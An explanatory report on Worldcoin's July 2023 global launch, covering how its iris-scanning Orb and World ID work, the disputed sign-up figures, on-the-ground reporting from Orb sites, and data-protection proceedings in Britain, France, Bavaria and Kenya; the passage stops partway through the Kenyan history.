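# Worldcoin's global launch in July 2023 and how it was received

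## What was launched on 24 July 2023

Worldcoin, a project now called World, opened worldwide on 24 July 2023 after a long trial and released its token, WLD, the same day. The project scans people's irises and gives them a digital credential called World ID, along with some cryptocurrency where the law allows. World ID carries no name but marks its holder as a real person who has not signed up before, which engineers call proof of personhood. A website that asks for it can keep out automated accounts and stop one person from posing as many, without learning who anyone is.

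### Founders, money and the trial

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, started Worldcoin in 2019, soon after leaving the presidency of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley startup funder. He recruited Max Novendstern, a financial-technology entrepreneur, and Alex Blania, then a doctoral student in physics (Schwartz, *OpenAI's Sam Altman raises $115 million for Worldcoin*, 2023). Novendstern left in 2021. Blania runs Tools for Humanity, which builds the Orb scanning device and the accompanying phone app. The Worldcoin Foundation, a separate body in the Cayman Islands, announced the launch, and its subsidiary World Assets Ltd. issued the token.

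Fortune (2021) reported that investors had put in about $25 million by October 2021, at a valuation of $1 billion. They included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later went bankrupt. The company raised another $100 million in 2022, at a valuation of $3 billion, and $115 million in May 2023, when it declined to give a valuation. These three sums total about $240 million.

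The founders first presented the project as a route to universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. According to Schwartz, the excitement over AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT gave Worldcoin a renewed purpose, because software that writes like a person makes it harder to know who is a person. The trial lasted 18 months, according to The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics for general readers, and produced about 2 million World IDs. Some scanning took place before the trial. Fortune reported 130,000 sign-ups, based on the company's figures, 21 months before the launch.

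### How a person signed up

To sign up, a user first installed the World App on a phone. The app generated two random private keys (long secret numbers), one for the World ID and one for a cryptocurrency wallet. It did not require a name, email address or phone number. It used the World ID key to compute a public "identity commitment", which others can see without being able to work out the key. Worldcoin stresses in its technical post *Privacy at Worldcoin* that neither key is related to the user's body, since the app generates both before the user visits an Orb.

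The user then went to an Orb, a shiny ball about the size of a large grapefruit, and showed it a QR code from the app. The Orb photographed the user's face in visible light and eyes in near-infrared. Software on the device checked that the user was a live human and picked out two sharp images of the irises. It then used these images to compute the iris code, a string of bits describing the texture of the iris.

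The obvious tool for this job would be a cryptographic hash, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. It fails here because the smallest change in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and no two photographs of the same eye are identical: the light shifts, or an eyelid droops. The iris code, a method more than 20 years old, tolerates such changes. The software applies a set of filters at many points of the iris and records two bits for each filter at each point. It can then compare two codes by their Hamming distance, the share of bits in which they differ:

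distance = (bits that differ) ÷ (bits compared)

The comparison ignores bits that fall on an eyelid. Two photographs of the same eye give a smaller distance than photographs of two different eyes, but not necessarily one close to zero. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, an essay published on launch day, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2023) treats a difference reliably below 10 per cent between scans of the same person as an improvement still to come.

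The Orb signed the iris code with a key locked inside its hardware, to show that the message came from a genuine device, and sent it with the identity commitment to a central server. The server compared the new code with every code it held. If the distance between the new code and any stored code fell below a set threshold, the server treated the applicant as someone who had signed up before and refused them. A threshold set too high would turn away newcomers whose eyes happened to resemble a stranger's, while one set too low would let the same person enrol twice. If the applicant passed, their identity commitment was added to a public list on a blockchain, and they then held a World ID.

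To use it, the app produced a zero-knowledge proof, which showed cryptographically that the user held the key to some entry on the list and revealed nothing else. Each proof also contained a number that stayed the same whenever the user returned to the same service for the same purpose but differed between services. This let a polling site reject a second vote without letting two sites match their records to follow one person. To claim the token, the app used the same kind of proof to show that its owner was on the list and had not claimed before, and gave a wallet address for the payment.

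Each newly verified person received 25 WLD, with further grants to follow. Tiago Sada, the head of product at Tools for Humanity, explained these terms in The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin launches token with more than two million sign-ups* (2023) and said people could now reserve tokens in the app before finding an Orb. The later grants were 1 WLD a week, according to the technology critic Molly White in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, published in launch week.

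### What happened to the images

Worldcoin promised that the Orb would process the images in its own memory and then destroy them, unless the user asked the project to keep them. Blockworks' *Worldcoin is here* describes a consent form with three choices. A person could refuse the scan, accept the scan but not the storage of images, or accept both, which meant agreeing to the transfer of the images to teams in the European Union and the United States.

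Worldcoin wanted the images to train the algorithm that computes the iris code, which its engineers were still changing. Users had an incentive to agree, because the project could automatically update their codes from the stored images when the algorithm changed. Those who declined might have to find an Orb again, which was difficult because there were so few. Worldcoin wrote that most users declined, but gave no figure. It later withdrew the storage option, as The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage* reported, and moved the images to users' phones.

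The promise to destroy images did not cover the iris code, because the server had to keep every code to recognise returning applicants. Yet in the same technical post, Worldcoin told users that they could request deletion of "all their personal data" with a few taps. A 2024 version of the project's whitepaper, which survives as WorldDAO's *Privacy*, states that the iris code stays on the project's servers even if the user asks for its deletion. The two statements agree only if an iris code is not personal data, a legal question that the project could not settle itself. A photo caption in the press article *What is Worldcoin?* (Roberts, 2023) repeated the company's assurance that biometric data never leaves the Orb. But by Worldcoin's own description, the iris code always left it, and so did the images of anyone who had agreed to storage.

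### The launch announcement

The Worldcoin Foundation's launch-day press release, *Worldcoin Project Launches*, mixes finished work with new releases and plans. The project had already completed its move to OP Mainnet, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum while relying on Ethereum for security. The Block dates the completion to the week before. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Crypto Project Officially Launches* mistakenly says the project launched OP Mainnet. The list of World IDs stayed on Ethereum, according to the whitepaper chapter copied in WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, and the project sent updates of the list to OP Mainnet.

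The Foundation also announced the World ID developer kit, software that lets other companies add a World ID check to their own sites. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin aims to safeguard human identity* (2023) had described the kit in April as available since mid-March. The WLD token, however, was new. World Assets created it on 24 July and released it to eligible people from the trial, who had only been promised it until then and could now send and trade it.

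The Foundation expected to offer scans in more than 35 cities across 20 countries "in the coming months", though Roberts wrote on launch day as if all 35 were already open. The press release names 13 cities that were to have Orbs immediately, and only "for a limited time": New York, Miami, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Mexico City, São Paulo, London, Paris, Dubai, Singapore, Hong Kong, Seoul and Tokyo. These were in addition to the places where scanning was already under way, which in April had been mainly Argentina, Chile, India, Kenya, Portugal and Spain.

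Worldcoin's expansion depended on having more Orbs. Sada told The Block that the number in circulation would rise from roughly 200 to about 1,500 by the end of the year. White counted 346 in use that week, and Buterin wrote of "only a few hundred". The Decoder quotes Worldcoin's forecast that 1,500 Orbs would raise sign-up capacity more than fivefold, which fits a starting number of about 300 or slightly fewer. Roberts reported that the company had already made about 1,500. These figures need not conflict, since some of the Orbs already made may not yet have been in use.

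The project missed the target by a wide margin. Protos' *Worldcoin misses its 2023 goal of one billion users by 994 million* (2024) cites an April 2024 report by the news site Semafor that Orbs were in short supply and only 300 to 500 were in use. A company figure of 1,500 in circulation does not appear until June 2025, in Fortune (2025). By December 2023, scanning had stopped in France, Brazil and India, as Fortune (2023) reported. The Foundation described the French and Brazilian sites as previews that it had never meant to last, and the wording of the July press release supports this for Paris and São Paulo. In India, where scanning had begun during the trial, the Foundation described the stop as a temporary pause.

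### The founders' letter

In *Introducing Worldcoin*, a short letter published alongside the press release, Blania and Altman (2023) write that they set out to build "a new identity and financial network owned by everyone". They say it might increase economic opportunity, tell humans from AI online "while preserving privacy", make worldwide democratic processes possible, and eventually show "a potential path to AI-funded UBI" (universal basic income).

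The letter is more cautious than its reputation suggests. The founders qualify the whole list with "if successful, we believe Worldcoin could", and further qualify the basic income claim with "eventually" and "potentially". They do not say who would pay this income, how much it would be or when it would start. The 25 WLD came from tokens the project had created itself, not from AI income. "Owned by everyone" was also still an aim, since in July 2023 Tools for Humanity was the only maker of Orbs and the iris codes were stored in a central database.

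Some of the founders' letter was already true at launch. Anyone in a country where the app was available could download it, and a person who passed the scan received a World ID. The founders' claim that a World ID lets people prove they are real and unique "while remaining completely private" is more doubtful. In the whitepaper, the project's engineers acknowledge that a server which helps the app prepare its proofs can connect a user's internet address with the user's public key, and they call this "a minor breach of privacy".

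In the best-known line, the founders describe Worldcoin as "an attempt at global scale alignment". They do not define "alignment", but their next sentences are about sharing "the coming technological prosperity", so they probably meant making the gains from AI serve the interests of people at large. In AI research, the word means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to, which nothing in the sign-up procedure does. The founders also wrote that the outcome was uncertain.

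The company called World ID a "digital passport", a comparison widely used at the time, including in Reuters' *OpenAI's Sam Altman launches Worldcoin crypto project* (2023). The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a passport establishes who somebody is and World ID was built to avoid doing so. The Foundation's press release relies on an estimate that 4.4 billion people lack a legal identity they can prove digitally, but World ID would not give them one because it has no name attached.

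### The American exception

Four of the 13 cities open at launch were in the United States, where people who were scanned received a World ID but no WLD. Under the terms of service, the tokens were "not intended to be available for use, purchase, or access by US persons". A representative at a New York site confirmed to Blockworks that people scanned in the country would be excluded from the distribution. White noted that people in several states and cities could not be scanned at all. Weiss (2023), in *Sam Altman's Worldcoin token nears $350 million market cap*, found that the project had even blocked American readers from the whitepaper.

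The founders explained the decision briefly in their letter, counting the US among places "where the rules are less clear", and Altman told Bloomberg there was "a great lack of certainty, to say it as mildly as possible". They didn't name a law or an agency. Weiss (2025), in *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*, thinks they were probably referring to the campaign against cryptocurrency firms under President Biden and Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of investment markets. Schwartz had already reported the decision in May.

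Later events support that reading. Gensler resigned in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office, and the commission dropped a series of cases against cryptocurrency companies. On 30 April 2025 Tools for Humanity announced that Americans could claim WLD, starting with Orbs in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville and San Francisco. Even then, Heath reported in *Sam Altman's eye-scanning project launches cryptocurrency in the US* that the token reached only "most of the US".

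### The project's own warnings

The Foundation disclosed the risks at the bottom of the page. It called the technology "experimental in nature", gave no guarantee that the network would operate as planned, and warned that people who lost money on WLD might have no regulator to turn to. A footnote to Worldcoin's launch post adds that no competent authority, in the EU or anywhere else, had reviewed or approved the whitepaper. Documents like these are good evidence of what the project offered and promised, because the people who wrote them also decided those things, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone wanted a World ID, whether the Orb was safe or whether the scanning was lawful.

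## How many people signed up, and why

On 26 July, two days after the launch, Altman posted on Twitter that there were "crazy lines around the world" and that the project had "one person getting verified every 8 seconds now". He attached a video of people queueing for a scan. He did not give a total or say over what period he had measured the rate. CryptoSlate's *Sam Altman says Worldcoin is onboarding eight users per second* quotes the post correctly, but its headline inverts the rate, making it 64 times higher.

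### The project's own figures

One verification every 8 seconds comes to 10,800 a day, or 75,600 a week, if the Orbs kept up that rate day and night. The hardware could have managed this, since White counted 346 Orbs in use that week and each would have needed only about 31 scans a day. But Altman was describing the rate "now", and if that was a busy hour, these totals are too high.

Altman's rate, if it lasted, was nearly twice the pace just before the launch. On 13 July Worldcoin announced 2 million World ID sign-ups and a weekly average of more than 40,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin surpasses 2M signups for its World ID program*. That average fits the first half of 2023, since Worldcoin said the second million came between January and July, and a million sign-ups at 40,000 a week takes 25 weeks. The average for the whole 18-month trial was lower, at about 26,000 a week.

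Worldcoin's blog made a slightly larger claim for the launch week as a whole, reporting that weekly verifications had risen by more than 100 per cent (The Block, *Worldcoin activity surges in week following launch, project claims*, 2023). That means more than 80,000 verifications if the starting point was 40,000. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman links 2 hot tech trends with his new Worldcoin*, Kharif and Miller (2023) put the running total at more than 2.1 million at the end of July and noted that the vast majority of these people had signed up before the launch. This total is consistent with the reported increase, since adding eleven days at the old pace and a week at double that pace to the 2 million on 13 July gives about 2.14 million.

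The figures are consistent with each other, but this supports them less than it seems to, because Altman or Worldcoin supplied the rate, the average and the growth, and Kharif and Miller give no separate source for their total. The figures would also be consistent if the project had exaggerated all of them by the same factor.

Worldcoin also reported that weekly active users of the World App had tripled and that new accounts had risen more than tenfold. Opening an account required only a phone, while verification required visiting an Orb. Verifications only doubled, which suggests that many people were curious or wanted a place in line for the token, but that far fewer were able or willing to visit an Orb.

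The doubling came in the first week in which a scan brought a token that people could sell, so it doesn't show how many people wanted a World ID rather than the 25 WLD. The project instead saw "a sustained increase in global demand for World ID as a standalone product", but one week is too short to show that an increase is sustained.

### What the blockchain records show

WLD moves on public blockchains, so anyone can count the wallets that hold it. Knight (2023), in *Worldcoin Hype Causes Optimism to Leapfrog Arbitrum in Daily Transactions*, reported more than 250,000 holders two days after the launch. Knight also found that the Optimism network (also called OP Mainnet) processed 844,290 transactions on 25 July and had overtaken its rival Arbitrum for the first time in six months. Knight attributed the rise mainly to Worldcoin and partly to an unrelated exchange.

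CryptoSlate looked at the blockchain in the same week and came to the opposite conclusion, finding just over 3,650 holders and judging that the data "suggest limited adoption". The most likely explanation is that the two outlets read different ledgers. CryptoSlate took its number from Etherscan, a site for looking up records on Ethereum, while the people who had been scanned received their tokens on OP Mainnet. The token can circulate on both networks, and each has its own list of holders. CryptoSlate was right that Altman had offered no evidence beyond a video, but if that is what happened, its own count missed nearly all of the users.

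Knight's count is better, though it measures the trial more than the launch. At Altman's rate, the Orbs would have verified about 22,000 people in two days, so more than 90% of the 250,000 holders must have been trial users collecting the tokens they had been promised, or traders who had bought the token and never used an Orb.

A later count excludes traders. By 15 August, 520,000 addresses had claimed 16 million WLD, according to U.Today's *Worldcoin Claims Soar Past 16 Million WLD After Epic Launch* (2023), which used data from Dune, a service for querying blockchains. Each World ID could claim the sign-up grant only once, so this is good evidence from outside the project that several hundred thousand World IDs existed, but it doesn't prove that there were 2 million. The claimants were less than a quarter of the 2.2 million sign-ups that Fintech News Hong Kong reported in the weeks after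 the launch. Some of the others lived in the United States or other places where they could not receive the token, and some may not have bothered to claim it. Not every address belonged to the person whose eyes the Orb had photographed, since Kharif and Miller mention black-market sales of World IDs.

Knight, CryptoSlate and U.Today all counted tokens or wallets. The public list of identity commitments would have been a more direct measure of sign-ups, though an entry there proves only that the project's server accepted a key.

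### The Hong Kong count

In Hong Kong, where scanning was new, the local firms that operated the Orbs reported their own numbers. Ausvic Capital, a venture capital firm in the government-backed Cyberport business park, registered 200 people on Monday 24 July and 100 more on Tuesday. Its director, Alan Li, said the firm had capped hourly registrations. Measurable Data Token, a blockchain company, registered more than 200 people in its first six hours and an estimated 400 on Tuesday. Its co-founder, Heatherm Huang, noticed that many of the people it registered were already familiar with cryptocurrency.

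Fintech News Hong Kong published these figures and two other outlets published versions of them, but all three reports use the same count. tech360.tv's *ChatGPT Creator's Iris Crypto Project Gains Hong Kong Users Amid Controversy* credits the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Finneseth's *Worldcoin signups fizzle amid concerns over privacy and data centralization* also credits the newspaper, and gives 200 first-day registrations at each of the city's three sites. That may be a little high for one of them. Quinn's *I had my irises scanned by Sam Altman’s Worldcoin Orbs* describes a Tuesday visit to a site near Jordan station, where staff said about 100 people had signed up on Monday, when the site opened only at 4 p.m. The city's first-day total was probably between 500 and 600.

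These modest numbers spread because of a remark about Hong Kong's share. According to Fintech News Hong Kong, the city accounted for nearly half of the sign-ups in all of Worldcoin's *new* markets. tech360.tv dropped that qualification and wrote of nearly half of first-day sign-ups "globally". Finneseth went further, citing Huang for the claim that Hong Kong's 600 sign-ups were more than half of all new registrations across 20 countries, "which totaled only 1000", and concluded that the public had lost interest.

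A world total of 1,000 cannot be right if the trial figures are even roughly true. Finneseth's own article quotes an average of more than 40,000 sign-ups a week, or about 5,700 a day. Sign-ups would have to have fallen by more than four-fifths on the day the project began handing out a token with a price, although scanning had not stopped in the trial countries. With the word "new" restored, the figures imply that the newly opened cities together scanned perhaps 1,000 to 1,300 people on the first day, which in Hong Kong started in the afternoon. Huang could count the people at his own Orb, but he must have relied on Worldcoin or other operators for the share.

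Even read correctly, the remark makes the launch look somewhat less impressive. At 1,300 a day, the new cities would have added about 9,000 people in a week, but doubling the trial's pace required an extra 40,000. Even if registrations everywhere had doubled on the second day, as they did at Huang's site, the new cities would have supplied less than half of the increase. If the pace did double, most of the extra sign-ups came from countries where Worldcoin had been scanning for months. Kenya alone had more than 350,000 sign-ups, or about one World ID in six. The Kenyan figure is from Reuters, and Fortune (2023) repeated it on 2 August, the day the government there halted the scanning.

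### What reporters saw at the Orbs

Reuters sent reporters to three cities in the first two days, and KSL's *'Verified human': Worldcoin users queue up for iris scans* carries their story. In Tokyo on Tuesday, they found people at a cryptocurrency conference queuing in front of an Orb flanked by placards reading "Orbs are here". People at such a conference are especially likely to wait in line for a new token. In London on Monday, two Worldcoin representatives in the lobby of an east London co-working space dealt with "a small stream of people" and gave each a T-shirt and a sticker afterwards. In a Bengaluru shopping mall, operators approached passers-by and offered to show them how to sign up.

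The scene Quinn found in Hong Kong was more like London than Tokyo. About a dozen people were in the makeshift shop, and Quinn contrasted this with the queues round the block in Altman's videos. Nobody was on the street drawing customers in. Some visitors took selfies with a spare Orb. CryptoSlate mentions users who found no line at a site in Dubai.

The visits by Reuters and Quinn don't refute Altman, because they took place before his post and because, among a few hundred Orbs, some can draw crowds while others sit idle. An average of 31 scans a day would look like a small stream of people at most sites. But the visits do make "crazy lines around the world" a poor description of the typical site in the newly opened cities, and they show that a video of one queue is weak evidence of how busy other sites were.

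The people Reuters interviewed gave different reasons for signing up. Christian, a 34-year-old graphic designer in London, was "intrigued", and his reasoning was the closest to the project's own argument. He expected it to become hard to tell AI from humans and thought World ID might solve the problem. Saeki Sasaki, 33, saw a risk in letting a company collect data about his eyes but liked to keep up with new cryptocurrency projects. He admitted he had been "a bit scared" and said it was too late to undo the scan.

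Others signed up for the money. Ali, a 22-year-old chemical engineering student in London who had put some of his student loan into cryptocurrency, thought he could sell his 25 tokens for $70 to $80, and had told his brother to come along for "free money". At Tuesday's price of about $2.30, they would have sold for $57. Sujith, an 18-year-old commerce student in Bengaluru, told Reuters that an operator had asked whether he would like some free coins as he walked past, and he thought "why not?"

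In Hong Kong, Quinn found that people who came for a scan had little interest in the project's ideals: "It was all about the tokens." When Quinn asked the staff what a World ID was for, they also talked about the token and hardly discussed proving oneself human online. An older Mandarin-speaking couple who had wandered in seemed confused but went through with the scan.

Few of these people knew much about what they had agreed to. Christian and Ali had not read Worldcoin's privacy policy, and Sujith had not read the fine print. The policy warned that the project might pass data to subcontractors and that governments and other authorities could access it, though it also described encryption and other safeguards. Ali called this "quite concerning" but thought plenty of companies had his data already. In Bengaluru, most of those interviewed told Reuters they were not worried about privacy.

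A handful of interviews can show that some people signed up for the money and that some did so without reading the terms, but not in what proportions. The reporters spoke mainly to people who had already agreed to a scan, so the interviews leave out the shoppers in Bengaluru who said no and walked on. London and Hong Kong were also new markets, with a minor share of the sign-ups. Tokyo already had Orbs during the trial, as Finneseth notes, but the people in the queue there had come to a cryptocurrency conference. Their reasons, and those of a London student who dabbles in cryptocurrency, cannot explain why 350,000 Kenyans had their eyes scanned. Still, it may matter that the token came up in every city, including the one where the staff were explaining the product. The token as a motive fits the timing of the rise better than Worldcoin's theory of demand for World ID alone.

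### Later totals

The number of people scanned continued to lag behind the number of accounts. In April 2025 an official account of the project announced 26.1 million World IDs, while the project's own count of "unique humans" was 12.35 million. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reported Tools for Humanity's explanation that only the smaller number had completed verification. By January 2026 the app had nearly 40 million users and the project had more than 17 million verified people, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*. The verified totals are the right ones to compare with the 2.1 million of July 2023.

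The company's figure for April 2026 was about 17.9 million people. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes them as sign-ups for World ID, which by then accepted a selfie or a government document as well as an Orb scan. Gizmodo's *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* describes them as verified by Orb, which is more likely given the January count of verified people.

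Altman's post about one person verifying every eight seconds implied a rate of 75,600 a week. By these totals, the project verified well above that on average, with about 112,000 people a week between the end of July 2023 and April 2025 and about 110,000 a week over the following year. It could therefore plausibly have reached the rate Altman gave at launch, although the later numbers also come from the company. Growth seems to have slowed in early 2026, when the total rose by less than 900,000 from late January to mid-April, or about 80,000 a week at most.

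All of these rates are tiny compared with the project's goal of a billion people, and Weiss noted that Blania has spoken of scanning billions. By April 2026 the project had reached less than 2 per cent of that goal, and at 110,000 sign-ups a week the rest would take about 170 years. In June 2026 Business Insider reported that Tools for Humanity, which had more than 500 employees, was laying off staff. In an email to employees quoted by Gizmodo, the company mentioned a new stage of strategy and did not blame slow sign-ups.

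Gizmodo blames the slow adoption partly on the need to travel to an Orb. Sada told Axios in April that the company would put enough Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles for most residents to be within five to ten minutes of one. The Wall Street Journal had reported a month earlier that about 1.1 million of the project's users, roughly 6 per cent of the total, were in North America, almost a year after Americans became eligible for the token.

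## What regulators asked, and what they found

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a company to identify people by their biometric data only in narrow cases, and Worldcoin could rely only on explicit, freely given consent. The company must also assess the risks before it starts and let people have their data erased. Offering crypto tokens as a reward puts the consent in doubt, because someone short of money may not feel free to turn them down. Britain kept almost the same rules when it left the EU, and Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 has similar ones.

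Within days of the launch, regulators in Britain, France and Germany confirmed they were looking into Worldcoin, but none had yet found that it broke the law. Eight weeks before the launch, Kenya's regulator had written to the company's lawyers, telling it to stop scanning.

### Britain

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told reporters on 25 July that it would make enquiries about Worldcoin. Worldcoin replied that it complied with all laws and never sold or shared personal data without explicit consent, according to The Block's *UK data protection regulator looking into Sam Altman’s Worldcoin* (2023). CoinDesk's *UK Information Commission to Make Inquiries About Worldcoin* (2023) quotes the project as saying it followed "very, very local and very specific rules and regulations" wherever it had an Orb.

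In a statement published on 31 July, the ICO (2023) set out the general rules. An organisation must assess the risks before it processes biometric data of this kind, and must consult the ICO about any high risk it cannot reduce. If it relies on consent, people must give that consent freely and be able to withdraw it "without detriment". The ICO mentioned Worldcoin only in the last sentence, where it repeated that it would be making enquiries, and did not accuse the project of anything.

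Someone filed a freedom-of-information request the same day, and the ICO refused to confirm or deny what it held because its enquiries were "still at an early stage". On 4 July 2024, the ICO (2024) told another requester that it had contacted Worldcoin and received information from it, but was still making enquiries and had reached no conclusions. It does not appear to have published any since. Tools for Humanity's chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, told Fortune in June 2025 that the company had been meeting the ICO and other regulators ahead of an expansion in Britain, but such meetings do not amount to clearance.

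### Why the case went to Bavaria

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, was blunter than the ICO. On 28 July it said that the legality of Worldcoin's data collection "seems questionable". It had not yet made a finding, and it added that Bavaria had jurisdiction.

Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several EU countries answers mainly to the data protection authority where it has its main EU establishment. This lead supervisory authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities comment on the draft. In an emergency, another authority can stop the processing in its own country for up to three months. Tools for Humanity and the Worldcoin Foundation each had a subsidiary in the Bavarian city of Erlangen, so the case went to BayLDA, the data protection authority for private companies in Bavaria.

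Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA, writes in its decision that it first looked at Worldcoin at the end of 2022 because of press coverage. It then had to settle which authority was responsible for the case and deal with queries from other regulators. In April 2023, in response to a request for information from the French authority, it opened a formal investigation by asking for the project's risk assessment. No one in the EU had complained to a regulator by the time of the launch.

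BayLDA was still examining the project when Worldcoin launched, and decided that month to investigate in more detail. Worldcoin did not need to wait, because the GDPR does not require prior approval. A company must consult the authority first only if its own assessment shows high risks that it cannot reduce. Worldcoin's assessment was dated 21 March 2023, and BayLDA has left its adequacy to a separate decision.

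BayLDA also limited the case to events on or after 24 July 2023, when the Foundation took over responsibility for the data from Tools for Humanity. Its order to erase iris codes covers only those collected from that day on, not those from the trial.

### What BayLDA found

BayLDA inspected the Erlangen offices in September 2023 and told Worldcoin in December that its storage of iris codes was not safe enough. It issued its decision in December 2024, after the Spanish and Portuguese authorities had commented on a draft. It found that the Foundation had stored the codes insecurely, kept them without a valid legal basis and given users no way to have them erased.

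From the launch until 14 May 2024, the Foundation kept the iris codes as plain text in a database on Amazon's cloud service. Anyone who got into the database could read them. BayLDA compared the safeguards around it, such as firewalls and two-factor logins, to those of an online shop. It wanted the project to protect the codes themselves, so that a thief who got past every other barrier would find nothing usable. Encrypting the whole database would not have achieved this, because a database has to hold the codes in readable form while it is running, and Worldcoin's ran day and night.

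BayLDA argued mainly that a leak would do permanent damage, because people cannot "grow" a new eye the way they can change a stolen password. Users could sign up at 18 and might live another 80 years, so BayLDA considered risks up to about 2100, including attacks by foreign states and new laws that would force Worldcoin to hand over the iris codes. A thief could match a stolen code against another iris database, or enter it in a foreign police system as a wanted criminal's.

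The Foundation replied that mass theft was unrealistic given its security, which it said went far beyond industry standards. BayLDA's reasoning rests on what could happen, and it points to no actual theft. Some of its examples are far-fetched, such as the suggestion that someone could in individual cases rebuild parts of an iris image from the code and see signs of an eye tumour. But its main argument does not depend on these examples. If a leak can never be undone, even a small yearly chance of one matters over 80 years. BayLDA reprimanded the Foundation for the whole period of plain-text storage.

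The other two findings depended on whether an iris code is personal data. The Foundation said it was not, because no name was attached to it and no outsider could reproduce it without an Orb and the project's private algorithm. BayLDA answered that data can identify someone without a name if it singles that person out, which is the purpose of an iris code. It also claimed that the Foundation could match codes to people by computing codes from good photographs on social media. The Foundation disputed this because the Orb uses high-resolution infrared cameras. The Foundation may be right, but BayLDA's conclusion would stand without the claim about photographs.

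The Foundation also argued that it was checking only for "a person" in general, not anyone in particular. This mattered because the GDPR's strictest rules apply to biometric data only when a company uses them to identify people uniquely. The rules don't cover simple authentication, which compares a person with one stored record to confirm a claim, as when an employee opens a door. Worldcoin's server compared each newcomer with everyone on file. BayLDA pointed out that besides establishing that the newcomer was human, the server also checked whether that particular person had been there before, and refused the World ID and the tokens if so.

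The strict rules therefore applied, and Worldcoin needed explicit consent for everything it did with the codes. But its consent form only asked users to let the Orb compute their code and the server compare it with the codes already stored. The form did not ask for consent to keep the code afterwards and compare it with every later applicant's. For that, the Foundation relied on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires no consent.

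The right to erasure raises a harder problem because it conflicts with Worldcoin's design. The World App showed the iris code as data that users could not delete. The project's reason was that people who deleted it could sign up again as if they were new. A website that had banned someone could then not recognise them. The Foundation warned that deletion on demand would defeat the purpose of World ID, but BayLDA decided in favour of the users.

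BayLDA ordered the Foundation to offer erasure within a month of the decision becoming final and to obtain explicit consent within two months. The Foundation must also delete the codes collected since the launch, if it still has them. It risks penalties of €50,000 for each main order it ignores and €5,000 for each missing confirmation. These would total €440,000 if it ignored every order and confirmation, less than half a per cent of what Tools for Humanity raised in May 2023. BayLDA explained in *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) that it had left any additional fines to separate proceedings, along with complaints about matters such as the scanning of minors.

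### The new storage system and the appeal

By the time of the decision, Worldcoin had changed how it stored the codes. In May 2024 (the decision gives both the 8th and the 15th) it introduced secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without any of them holding all the data. The software splits each iris code into two shares that look like random numbers. In a simple version, to store the number 7, one party would hold 52 and the other −45, which add up to 7, but neither party could work out the 7 from its own number.

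Tools for Humanity's German company held one set of shares and the Foundation's German subsidiary held the other. When someone new came to an Orb, each company compared the new code with its own shares, and Tools for Humanity added the two partial results to get the Hamming distance. The first version still sent the new code to both companies in plain text and split it into shares only after the person had passed.

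The Foundation said it had deleted the original codes voluntarily and that the shares were not personal data. BayLDA disagreed, because anyone who combined the two sets of shares could restore every code. The Foundation controlled one of the two holders, and both used Amazon's cloud. BayLDA put off judging whether the new system was secure enough, but it applied its orders on consent and erasure to the shares as well. The change also ended users' option to delete their iris codes, which had been available from 2 April to 8 May 2024. The Foundation then told BayLDA that it had no duty to delete the shares.

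Kieran told Biometric Update that the decision concerned processes the company had discontinued, and that the system now split each code into three pieces. This is a fair answer to the reprimand, which covers only the plain-text period, but it doesn't address the orders about the shares, which belonged to the system that replaced plain-text storage.

The company appealed, and DL News reported that a Bavarian court would hear the case. The company argues that the EU needs a clear definition of anonymised data, which the GDPR does not provide. No court ruling appears to have followed, and the orders do not bind the Foundation until the decision is final. In October 2025 the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works asked Austria's authority for emergency measures until the European procedure produced a final decision (*Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin“*). It attached a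 page from the project's website showing that scanning in Germany had stopped until further notice.

### Kenya

A week after the launch, crowds gathered at the Kenyatta International Convention Centre in Nairobi to have their eyes scanned. The Foundation told Blockworks (*Worldcoin faces setback in Kenya as operations halted*) that tens of thousands of people had queued over three days, while The Block cites local reports of thousands. The crowds matched the "crazy lines" Altman had described, which reporters elsewhere had mostly not found. At the rate Altman gave, one verification every 8 seconds, all the Orbs in the world would have scanned about 32,000 people in three days, so if the Foundation's figure is right, many people in Nairobi must have queued without being scanned.

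The authorities dispersed the crowd on 1 August, citing security, according to The Standard's *Government suspends registration of Worldcoin*. The next morning the interior minister, Kithure Kindiki, suspended Worldcoin "until relevant state agencies certify the absence of any risks" to the public, according to The EastAfrican's *Kenya suspends Worldcoin data collection programme amid safety concerns* (2023). The project said it had paused verification itself "in an effort to mitigate crowd volume" and would return with better crowd control. Blania apologised to Kenyans "for the delay" in a post quoted by Techweez (2023). Government agencies were also to examine data protection and what Worldcoin meant to do with the data, according to Fortune. Kenyan media reported a police raid on the project's Nairobi warehouse a few days later.

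The dispute was more than a year old by then, as the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) shows. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), the Kenyan regulator, gave evidence that it learned in March 2022 that Tools for Humanity was collecting biometric data and sending it abroad. On 23 June 2022 it told the company to restrict processing until 60 days had passed or the company had shown a clear lawful basis. The company stopped the Orb sign-ups but kept the app running. On 14 September its lawyers wrote that it would go ahead. The next day the ODPC gave the company's German subsidiary a certificate of registration, and in April 2023 it registered the American parent.

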